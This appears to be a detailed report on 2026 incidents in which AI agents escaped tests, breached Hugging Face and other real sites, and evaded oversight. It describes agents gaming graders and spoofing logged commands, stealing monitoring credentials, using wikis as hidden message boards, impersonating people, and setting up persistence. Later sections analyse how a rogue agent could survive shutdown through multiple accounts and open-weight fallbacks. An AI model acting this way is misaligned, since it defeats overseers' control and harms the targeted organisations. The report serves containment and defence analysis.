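Once they were inside, the agents moved much faster. An agent ran its first command on a production machine at 16:07 on 11 July. OpenAI reports that the agents went from that machine to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the decisive step came at 22:43, about six and a half hours after the first command, when a single stolen credential gave the agents control of several clusters at once.

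Hugging Face cut the agents off about 46 hours after the first command, but they had gained control in less than a third of that time. To keep them from gaining control, the company would have had to notice and stop them during Saturday night. The stolen credential was so powerful only because Hugging Face had mistakenly given it far too many permissions, and the agents might have needed much longer on a better-configured network. But such mistakes are common, and agents that can try hundreds of paths an hour are likely to find them.

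The claim that rogue agents are slow therefore fits only the first half of the attack. Responders who spotted the agents when they first reached the internet would have had three days to protect Hugging Face, but if they didn't notice until the agents ran a command in production, they would have had only hours to protect the rest of the network.

### Traces and attempts to hide

The agents' operational security was poor. They used a computer outside OpenAI and Hugging Face as a base for the attack and left their logs on it. Hugging Face's team retrieved some of those logs while countering the intrusion, and most of what outsiders know about the 17,600 actions comes from the retrieved logs. The agents also scrambled much of the data they stole, but Hatagale reports that they left the key in their own logs. According to noze, investigators recovered four times as many secrets with the key as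 a plain search of the records had found.

The agents hid their communications better, sending commands and results through ordinary public services, including public datasets on Hugging Face and more than 100 single-use web addresses. Traffic to well-known sites seldom looks suspicious, and if defenders had closed one channel, the agents could have moved to another.

Some agents also tried to alter the records of their work. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful spoofing, in which an agent ran a different command from the one it appeared to run, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be true if the logs were intact but recorded a misleading command, in which case a monitor reading them could still misunderstand what an agent had done.

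The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The agents also described their deceptions openly in their chains of thought, so investigators could read their plans. That might not be possible with an agent that was hiding from people.

The traces that agents carelessly left behind helped later agents as well as investigators. On 19 July, agents built on another unreleased model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage, and used them to become administrators again. OpenAI had removed earlier agents' access to the server two weeks before, but by then other agents had broken in and left new tools behind. Gruetzemacher's distinction between containing an agent and removing it also applies to the tools agents leave behind.

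False evidence can itself create work for responders. The agents scattered pieces of benchmark code around Hugging Face's systems, and responders could not tell them apart from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. SANS reports that the company therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The SANS report is by someone who helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, which Hugging Face's team reviewed.

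### Who paid, and who could switch the agents off

Inference costs did not limit these agents, because OpenAI was paying. If 700 agents worked for 24 hours at $12 to $22 an hour each, the rate for two commercial models in the Android coding tests, the bill would be about $200,000 to $370,000. On the rented server in the earlier example, it would be about $18,000. The true cost is unknown, and OpenAI allowed some of the agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy. Rogue agents that had to pay for their own inference could hardly afford to fail so often unless they had a cheap model or a lot of stolen money.

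Outside OpenAI, the agents relied on credentials that people had accidentally exposed online and on a computer that its owner had left open to anyone. They didn't have to pass an identity check or pay a bill, and their dependence on several small services did little to restrain them.

The agents' dependence on OpenAI was a much stronger limit, once the company used it. The agents sent commands through outside machines, but the models ran on OpenAI's computers. After the alert on 19 July, responders began stopping the runs within six hours. In the first hours of 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that served as message boards, and that day they also blocked the evaluation. OpenAI needed ten days to find the last running checkpoint of a model family, even though it controlled the computers.

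In the hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, agents also gained access to the systems that OpenAI relied on to stop them. They read 956 secrets in OpenAI's research environment, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and took full control of a cluster. An agent trying to keep itself running might have used the monitoring credentials to interfere with that tool.

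### The burden of investigation

METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI supplied free. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They focused mostly on a single week. At the prices in the last example, the investigation cost at least as much as a day of the attack.

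OpenAI's own investigation probably cost far more. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for it might have cost between $4 million and $15 million. Fortune also reports that OpenAI estimates its new controls will add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training.

Hugging Face used AI agents too, to analyse the attack, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, and ran it on its own computers. A company that has no such model ready could lose part of the containment window finding one.

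A large volume of failed actions therefore makes the attack easier to notice, but it also gives investigators far more to read before they can be sure what the agents did and whether they left anything behind. Defenders can limit this problem by rebuilding systems from clean copies before they understand the whole attack, as Hugging Face did.

### If the agents had tried to survive

These agents were trying to get a test score, and most showed no sign of pursuing anything beyond the test. They also took some care not to cause damage. According to Fortune, they only simulated commands that could have destroyed something in Hugging Face's cloud systems. An agent trying to survive might have made fewer attempts, hidden its reasoning and moved more slowly, which could have delayed its detection.

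It would also have used its access differently. From early on 12 July, the agents had administrative control for about 33 hours at a company whose business is storing models, many of them open-weight. In Palisade's successful four-machine chain, each copy took about 54 minutes. An agent that found suitable GPUs could have had time to set up several copies of an open-weight model, though these would probably have been less capable than the models that broke in. The agents did protect their access by setting up self-restarting programs on eleven of Hugging Face's machines, so deleting individual programs would not have removed the agents.

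The two companies stopped the agents in this incident, so the containment window was longer than their response time. But the developer took eleven and a half days to notice, and a response that slow would be a poor defence against an agent that used the time to spread.

The circumstances were also unusual because OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without OpenAI's usual instructions or the second model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the harness and instructions it uses in its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI's customers are therefore much less likely to see this behaviour than its testers were, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out such safeguards.

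## Other incidents and how long they took to notice

Hugging Face noticed its intruders within about two days, but it had security staff and software monitoring for intrusions. In other incidents of 2026, people took from a few hours to seven months to notice what an agent had done. The table lists the main incidents in the order they became public. "First notice" is the earliest date somebody spotted the activity, whether or not they realised that an AI agent was behind it. A cell is blank where no source gives the date.

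| Incident (2026) | First action | First notice | Shutdown | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 11 July | 13 July (Hugging Face), 19 July (OpenAI) | 13 July (access cut), 29 July (last checkpoint) | 16 July |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations | April | | | 30 July |
| Agents in UK AI Security Institute tests target real people | 25 July | 28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
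| OpenAI agents use a German wiki as a message board | 24 May | By 19 June (site administrator) | 22 June (most activity stops) | 4 September |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system | January | August | | 9 September |
| Gemini models enter three companies | | | | September |
| Agents misuse the scanning service urlquery.net | 6 March or earlier | | | 23 September |
| OpenAI agents enter Australian health websites | June | | | 23 September |
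| Agents try to hack a Canadian government archive | 28 May | | | 30 September |
| Agents on Tencent Cloud probe a mapping service | By 28 September | By 4 October (outside researchers) | | 4 October |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | 18 July | | | 9 October |
| Agents run by Trajectory Labs probe Epoch AI's website | 20 October | 20 October (Epoch AI) | 2 November | By 16 November |

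In some of these cases there may have been nothing left to shut down. A test run ends when the agent finishes or uses up its budget, which can be long before anybody learns what it did.

### Agents that somebody caught quickly

The agents that probed Epoch AI's website were very noisy. Trajectory Labs, a research company, was testing how agents behave when given an impossible task. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that the company asked the agents for the official answers to nonexistent problems from FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark, and told them repeatedly never to stop or give up. On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch's real website for administrator passwords and evaluation logs. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not verified this.

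Epoch noticed the activity itself and opened a "hotline" through which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours the agents sent 487 messages, some in the names of real employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy address on the site. AndreyEx and GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* give the same figure for requests. The agents therefore made about 200 requests a minute, or five each, not counting their other traffic. Trajectory Labs found out separately by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says that the agents did not access any private data.

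Catching the agents quickly didn't keep them away from the site. Trajectory Labs moved the test to a local copy, but on 23 October some agents identified it as a copy, found the real site's IP address and connected to it directly. When Trajectory Labs blocked the addresses they had used, one agent switched to another. After the company blocked all direct connections, an agent read the site's public pages through an outside web-reading service. The agents also used a shared store of software packages as a message board, as OpenAI's agents had done in the months before the Hugging Face attack. From 26 October Epoch agreed to further tests on its live site, and Trajectory Labs suspended all testing on 2 November.

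Trajectory Labs could presumably have ended the runs on the first day. Instead it kept the agents running and struggled to block them from one website, which is much harder than switching them off. A company that depends on its agents for daily work might be tempted to make the same choice.

The agents that AISI was testing in July took far fewer unsanctioned actions, but AISI still noticed them within days. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge across seven models, with internet access allowed and the developers' cyber filters switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

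Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to slip malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. The agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

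On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Tor can hide a user from the website they visit, but using it exposed the agent to AISI because Tor traffic is unusual on a research institute's network.

Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. By then, two to three and a half days had passed since the first unsanctioned action, so noticing took about 98% of the response time. AISI says its general monitoring caught the traffic only after the fact, and that it is now building a way to monitor evaluations as they run. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives 4 August as the date of disclosure.

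Telling the agent to stop might not have worked. In its review, Anthropic told Mythos 5 that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the company still found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began".

Automatic shutdown can fail too. In an OpenAI incident described in ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, an agent got onto the internet from a test environment that was supposed to be fully isolated. Monitoring detected it within minutes, but the automatic stop didn't work, and the agent kept running for more than two hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on AISI's hardened network took a little over five hours to gain control, so a two-hour delay could matter.

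An earlier case involved ROME, a research agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Hindustan Times reports that in December 2025 researchers noted that ROME agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency and open reverse SSH tunnels, which let an outside server reach a machine behind a firewall. Mining software normally exchanges data with outside machines for as long as it runs, and a tunnel keeps an outgoing connection open, so a firewall that logs outgoing connections can record both, even if nobody is reading what the agent writes.

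### Agents that went unnoticed for months

Anthropic's models entered three organisations during hacking tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the tests dated back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). According to the Hindustan Times, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data from a real business and deleted records, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed, and an internal research model compromised unrelated accounts before backing off.

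Irregular designed a test that led to one of the incidents disclosed on 30 July. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers gave a simulated company an invented name that turned out to match a real web domain. Nearly every run stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful, models attacked the real site, took credentials and gained access to a production database. The site lacked several common protections.

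The same fault affected several of Irregular's customers. OpenAI separately disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited a real website in an Irregular test, treating the site as part of the simulation. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* adds that the model had been told it had no internet access.

Irregular says these attacks were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs were also full of attacks that the models were supposed to make, and existing monitoring tools flag most of those too. If a model made an unintended attack in one run out of 10,000 and a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the others, reviewers would have to read about 100 false alarms to find the real one. If the monitor flagged half of the 10,000 runs and each took ten minutes to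 check, the review would take over 800 hours of work. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

Anthropic's search through old logs uncovered three incidents but missed a fourth. In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gave its target the wrong internet address during a hacking exercise, which made the task unsolvable. *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (Indian Express, 2026) reports that the model could not quit the task and began looking for other ways to reach the target. It ended up in an outside organisation's system, where it read a user's personal information. According to ynet, the company found the incident only in August, about seven months after it happened.

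Less is public about Google's incident. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* cites a September Wall Street Journal report that Gemini models had escaped their test environment and hacked three companies.

OpenAI's agents left the largest public record. The collusion.wiki report *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which outside researchers published on 4 September, describes about 18,000 agent posts, most on a small German-language wiki. The agents had timed research tasks and were supposed to only read the internet, but they found a way to write to the wiki and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Before that, people had edited the wiki only about 20 times in a decade.

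The wiki's administrator was deleting the agents' pages by 19 June. One agent noticed that the deletions were in alphabetical order and made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. Visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI began on 21 June. The agents abruptly stopped the next day, apart from a few edits in early July. The researchers infer that OpenAI had discovered the wiki and stepped in.

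If they are right, OpenAI missed a chance to connect two warnings. Thirty-three addresses linked to OpenAI visited the wiki on 26 June, the day before on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue despite the alert about the package server. The visitors and the on-call staff may have worked on different teams, but anyone who knew about both message boards would have had good reason to stop the run.

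Some agents had been getting around their restrictions for longer. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, traced activity back to at least 6 March, 201 days before they published. Urlquery.net opens web addresses to check whether they are safe, and agents used it to reach pages they couldn't open themselves. In the first clear case, an agent seeking Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally packed a small program into a web address.

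The agents were doing ordinary research, but when simpler methods failed, some tried to hack the sites that held the data. Cable and colleagues found attempts against the University of New Mexico's digital library, the data service Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. They linked the last two attempts to the agents that had used the wiki. A follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), described failed attempts against a US Department of Education site and Canada's national archive. Agents had also probed sites across the US government without trying to hack them.

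On the day the first report appeared, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government websites* reports that the agents entered public health service sites in June and accessed non-public files. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement about three months later.

### Loud agents and inattentive defenders

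How much an agent does is a poor guide to how soon somebody notices it. Epoch spotted 40 agents on the day they arrived, and AISI took only days to find an agent responsible for fewer than 20 unsanctioned actions. The 18,000 posts were an enormous burst of activity for the wiki, but hardly anybody was reading it, and they came to public attention 103 days after the agents first wrote to it.

How noticeable an action is also depends on where it happens. An attempt to break into a database stands out on a mathematics website, but in a hacking test it looks like all the other attempts. A forbidden action may therefore be hardest to notice when the agent's job involves similar actions.

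The target often notices first, but only the operator can end the run. Epoch acted before Trajectory Labs knew anything was wrong, the wiki's administrator was deleting pages before any known visit from OpenAI, and Hugging Face detected its intruders six days before OpenAI's main response began. A target can block an address or delete a post, but it may not know whose agent is responsible, or even that an agent is involved. When Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site, it was marked as spam and never reached the police.

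Outside researchers recorded more than 2,600 attempts by agents on Tencent's cloud service to get information from Amap, a Chinese mapping service, according to TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’*. They published their first account on 4 October and recorded further attempts until 8 October. They exchanged messages with the agents by planting invisible text on a web page, but couldn't switch them off. Tencent later said that the activity came from tests of models made by other companies.

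### A median of 70 days to disclosure

Manifold Security, an AI security company, has compiled a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The incidents took place between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Manifold has a commercial interest in the problem, but several of the incidents in the table took longer than that.

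The 70 days include more than detection time, because companies usually take time to disclose an incident after detecting it. They may first need to fix the weakness, warn the people affected and agree on what to publish. Irregular waited for its customers to make their own announcements. The share of the delay due to detection varies greatly. AISI took about three days to notice its incident and another week to disclose it, whereas Anthropic took seven months to find its January incident and then disclosed it within weeks.

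The ledger also can't show how long agents kept running. A disclosure time of 70 days could describe an agent that broke into a company for an hour in April or one that ran continuously until June. The root cause was fully disclosed for only 24% of the incidents, and the exact model and version for 12%. Outsiders would struggle to work out a response time for most of them.

The number of incidents also depends on how they are counted. The Hindustan Times reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August. That is about 340 in a month, nearly six times as many as Manifold lists for 15 months. Some lists may also count one fault several times, since Irregular's single mistake led to disclosures by more than one company.

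### Incidents missing from every list

These records omit quiet agents that nobody found. Suppose 100 agents act without permission, and half of them are loud. Defenders find every loud agent within two days, but only one in five of the quiet ones, each after 300 days. A list of known incidents would contain 60 agents, 83% of them loud, with a median detection time of at most two days, even though half of all the agents took 300 days to find or were never found.

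The ledger also leaves out incidents that are slow to be disclosed. IT Brew describes it as of 30 October, so an incident that began on 1 September could appear only if someone disclosed it within 59 days. The median for recent incidents will probably rise as more of them become public.

Outsiders found many more traces once they knew what to look for. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding new sites after the wiki became public, and The Indian Express puts the number of sites used as message boards at ten or more. An independent researcher found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI had already disclosed part of this activity, but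 acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties reported them.

The volunteers could find only what each website had kept. The German wiki saves every edit of more than 64 characters, so researchers could reconstruct pages that the administrator had deleted. Some pages on other sites are permanently lost. Urlquery.net allows private scans, which don't appear in its public records. According to Yeni Şafak, the forensics firm Asymmetric Security found that agents collecting data from 55 websites had used private accounts and then deleted access records or made them inaccessible. The firm couldn't tell whether the agents were trying to hide what they had done or working around the limits of a test.

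The Australian case shows that surviving traces can be misleading. In urlquery.net's public records, Cable and colleagues saw only a few attempts against the health institute's site and no sign that any had succeeded, but they warned that they could not rule out successful attempts elsewhere. The prime minister's announcement, which probably concerned overlapping activity, showed that agents had got into government sites.

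The developers hold much fuller records and are still reviewing them. According to thezvi's *What Also Happened*, OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties, and Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were together examining tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these incidents may be minor.

Noisy agents are easier to find, so the known incidents can't establish that most rogue agents are noisy. The incidents do show that a noisy agent can go unnoticed for months. In nearly all of them, developers or evaluators were running the agent, so somebody could read the transcripts later. If an agent ran its own copy of an open-weight model on rented hardware, no developer would have its transcripts, and investigators would have only the records that its targets and hosting companies kept.

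## Dependence on a few providers, and open-weight models as a way around it

In most of these incidents, the company running the agents could have stopped them by switching off the model. An agent operating away from its developer still needs other companies to supply its model, server and means of payment, and any of them can refuse to serve it. How much this restrains the agent depends on how soon a company notices it and whether the agent can then switch to another provider.

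### Where each provider can stop an agent

Suppose a rogue agent runs its harness on a small rented server and sends its requests to a closed model. It rents larger machines from a cloud company for heavy work and pays with a card in a false name.

| Provider | What it can see | What it can cut off | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Prompts, answers, request times, account details | Every request from a key or account | Finding all the accounts, and telling misuse from ordinary work |
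| Cloud company | Machines rented, traffic volumes, bills | All the machines on an account | It seldom inspects what customers run |
| Hosting company | One small server, its traffic, complaints about it | The server that holds the harness | The agent looks like an ordinary web application |
| Payment company | Payer, payee and amounts | Future payments | The agent keeps what it has already paid for |
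| Holder of the weights | Access to the stored weights | The agent's chance to run the model elsewhere | Little, unless somebody steals the weights |

The model company is in the best position to detect and stop the agent. It can usually read the agent's prompts, although some business customers arrange for it to keep no record of theirs. It can also revoke an API key within minutes, and if 1,000 copies of the agent share that key, this stops all of them. If each copy has its own account, the company first has to work out which accounts belong to the agent.

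Action by a payment company takes the longest to affect an agent. If the company freezes a card, the agent keeps running until its credit runs out or its next bill is due. An agent that has prepaid for a month's hosting may have weeks to find another way to pay.

An agent built on a closed model usually doesn't have the model's weights, so copying its harness to a hundred servers doesn't stop the model company from cutting off its access.

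### GTG-1002

Attacks directed by people show how well model companies use this position. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it named GTG-1002 and linked to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group built a harness around Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and aimed it at about 30 organisations. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

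Anthropic spent the ten days after detection mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The ten days don't include the time Anthropic took to notice the operation, and the company doesn't say when it began.

To make the attack hard to notice, the operators had split it into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and had told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. At its peak, the operation made several requests a second, far more than a person could.

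Closing the accounts stopped Claude but didn't remove the attackers from the networks they had entered. In one database theft, Claude created a hidden user account that the attackers could use to return, and Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams. A rogue agent could leave itself a similar way back in and use it later while running on another company's model through an account there.

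Claude also invented some results. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A rogue agent would have nobody to check its claims, although it would soon find out if a password was wrong. The obstacle is probably smaller now, judging by GPT-6.2 Astra's success on AISI's hardened network.

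### Malware that calls a commercial model

Some malicious software contacts a commercial model while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program Google identified in June 2025. One version instructed Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's entire source code every hour so that antivirus software would not recognise it. The program's code contained the access key it used to reach Gemini. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTFLUX while the program was still unable to break into anything.

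An API key inside the code is a serious weakness for the attacker. Anyone who catches one copy of the program can read the key and report it, and revoking the key cuts off the model for every copy that uses it. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* describes LLM-enabled malware in general as fragile if the model companies revoke its keys.

The keys also help defenders find such programs. Researchers at SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched a year of files on VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* reports that they found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by mistake. By also searching for prompts written into the code, the researchers found MalTerminal, which may be the earliest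 known malware of this kind.

A rogue agent that calls a closed model carries both a key and prompts, so defenders who obtained its files could use these to search for other copies. But unlike a program with one key fixed in its code, the agent could look for a new key when the old one stopped working.

Attackers sometimes reveal more to the model company than they intend. An Iranian state group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used this information to disrupt the attackers' wider campaign.

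Monitoring what customers ask a model can also miss an attack entirely. Decipher's *Google* (2025) describes SesameOp, a backdoor that Microsoft's researchers discovered in July 2025. Its operators left commands in an OpenAI service for the malware to collect. OpenAI disabled the API key they used after reviewing the case with Microsoft. The account had never sent a request to a model, so a monitor that read only prompts would have had nothing to flag.

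### Stolen access and unlocked servers

An agent can avoid opening an account by using somebody else's. APT28, a Russian state-backed group, attacked Ukrainian targets with malware that used an open-weight model, hosted through Hugging Face, to write commands for finding and copying documents. Google Threat Intelligence Group believes the malware used stolen Hugging Face credentials. Google also describes QUIETVAULT, a program that uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for passwords and other secrets. The model company then receives requests from a real customer's machine and account, so they are harder to recognise as theft.

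Thieves also steal companies' cloud credentials and use them to run models or sell the access, leaving the companies with the bill. Security firms call this "LLMjacking". Researchers who scan the internet have repeatedly found model servers that anyone can use, often because the owner installed software for running an open-weight model and didn't set a password.

With stolen access, an agent avoids both the identity check and the bill, but the access seldom lasts. The owner may notice the charges, change a password or switch off the server. The thousands of keys in SentinelLABS' files suggest that replacements are not rare, although many of those keys may no longer work. The agent therefore has to keep stealing more, and each theft may lead an investigator to it.

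### Switching between providers

Some people think dependence on providers offers little protection, because no single company can shut down a well-prepared agent. It can keep accounts with several companies and move to an open-weight model if they all refuse to serve it.

Preparation matters because an agent without a working model can't do anything, including look for another model. If its only account closes, it stops for good unless it has already written a program that switches to a backup. If it has two accounts and one closes, it can use the other to get a replacement.

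Suppose that each account lasts ten days on average and that a replacement takes one day. An agent with only one account lasts ten days on average. With two accounts, the first closure comes after five days on average. The agent then has to replace the lost account before the other one closes, which it manages ten times out of eleven. It goes through an average of 11 rounds of about six days each, so it lasts about 65 days.

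The last column of the table covers the case where, after one in five account closures, the company warns the other companies and they immediately close the agent's remaining accounts.

| Accounts | Average survival if companies act alone | Average survival if one closure in five leads to a shared warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 65 days | 21 days |
| 3 | 252 days | 17 days |

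Each extra account lets the agent keep running much longer if companies act alone, but if they share warnings, a third account shortens that time because it could also set off a warning. Sharing works only if the warning contains something that the other companies can match to their own customers, such as a payment card, an internet address or a distinctive prompt. Some sharing already takes place, as Anthropic notified industry partners after the GTG-1002 case.

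The agent can rent small servers from many companies, but only a few developers sell access to the best closed models. Open-weight models weaken this restriction even for an agent that never rents a GPU, because other companies can host them and sell access. The strongest recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, but a company that sells it as a service needs a separate agreement if the company's revenue exceeds $20 million a year.

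### How far open-weight models lag behind

A fallback helps an agent only if the replacement model is good enough. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the leading open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best available model was not significantly better. The lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score.

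Those figures come from an index that combines many tests of general ability. Epoch AI thinks they may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, gives a shorter lag of two to five months in its autumn 2026 report, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking ability and puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result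 as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The gap had narrowed, since AISI put the lag at six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

But the narrower gap might not last. AISI measured it by matching GLM-5.2 with closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. AISI cautions that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that when AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind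 on hacking.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists the model's scores alongside those of closed models.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a command line) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
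| ExploitBench (developing exploits) | 74.7 | 91.0 | 100 |
| ExploitGym (exploiting known flaws) | 20.7 | 34.5 | 42.4 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to the leaders at command-line work, which a rogue agent would do constantly. But it scored only about half as high as GPT-6 Astra on ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on when they broke into Hugging Face. It was the best open-weight model in Agent Arena, a ranking based on more than 17,500 long sessions with real users, but placed only 13th overall. Its strongest test scores may therefore overstate how well it would do as an independent agent.

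Even so, an agent running on an open-weight model could do serious harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

The lag would matter more on long tasks than on short ones. Suppose the best closed model has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and horizons double every 131 days, the rate METR found for models since 2023. The half-life model then gives an estimate of the chance of success on the eight-hour job in the earlier example, which was to rent a second server under another name and copy the agent there.

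| Lag behind the best closed model | 50% time horizon | Success on an eight-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 hours | 71% |
| 4 months | 8.4 hours | 52% |
| 7 months | 5.2 hours | 34% |
| 12 months | 2.3 hours | 9% |

These are rough estimates, because a lag on a general index or on hacking tests may not carry over to long tasks. At the measured lags, an agent that lost access to its closed model and switched to an open-weight one would be noticeably worse at getting established somewhere new, but could still succeed fairly often. Its chances would be better if it moved while its closed model still worked.

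### The hardware an open-weight model needs

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, which reduces the computation, but all 2.8 trillion normally have to be in memory. IT之家 puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes with two bytes per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each. Compression usually makes the model's output somewhat worse.

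Even the compressed version is too large for the server in the cost example, whose eight H200 chips have about 1,100 gigabytes of memory. Running it would take two of these servers linked together. At the same rental rate, they would cost $86.40 an hour, nearly $2,100 a day or about $63,000 a month, so an agent with $10,000 could run the model for less than five days. Eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips have about 2,300 gigabytes, so one server with those chips would be enough.

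| Model | Memory for the weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, two bytes per parameter | 5,600 GB | Six servers of eight H200s |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, half a byte per parameter | 1,400 GB | Two servers of eight H200s |
| A 35-billion-parameter model, half a byte per parameter | 17.5 GB | One consumer graphics card |

Six servers are needed for the uncompressed model because five would leave almost no room for the text it works on.

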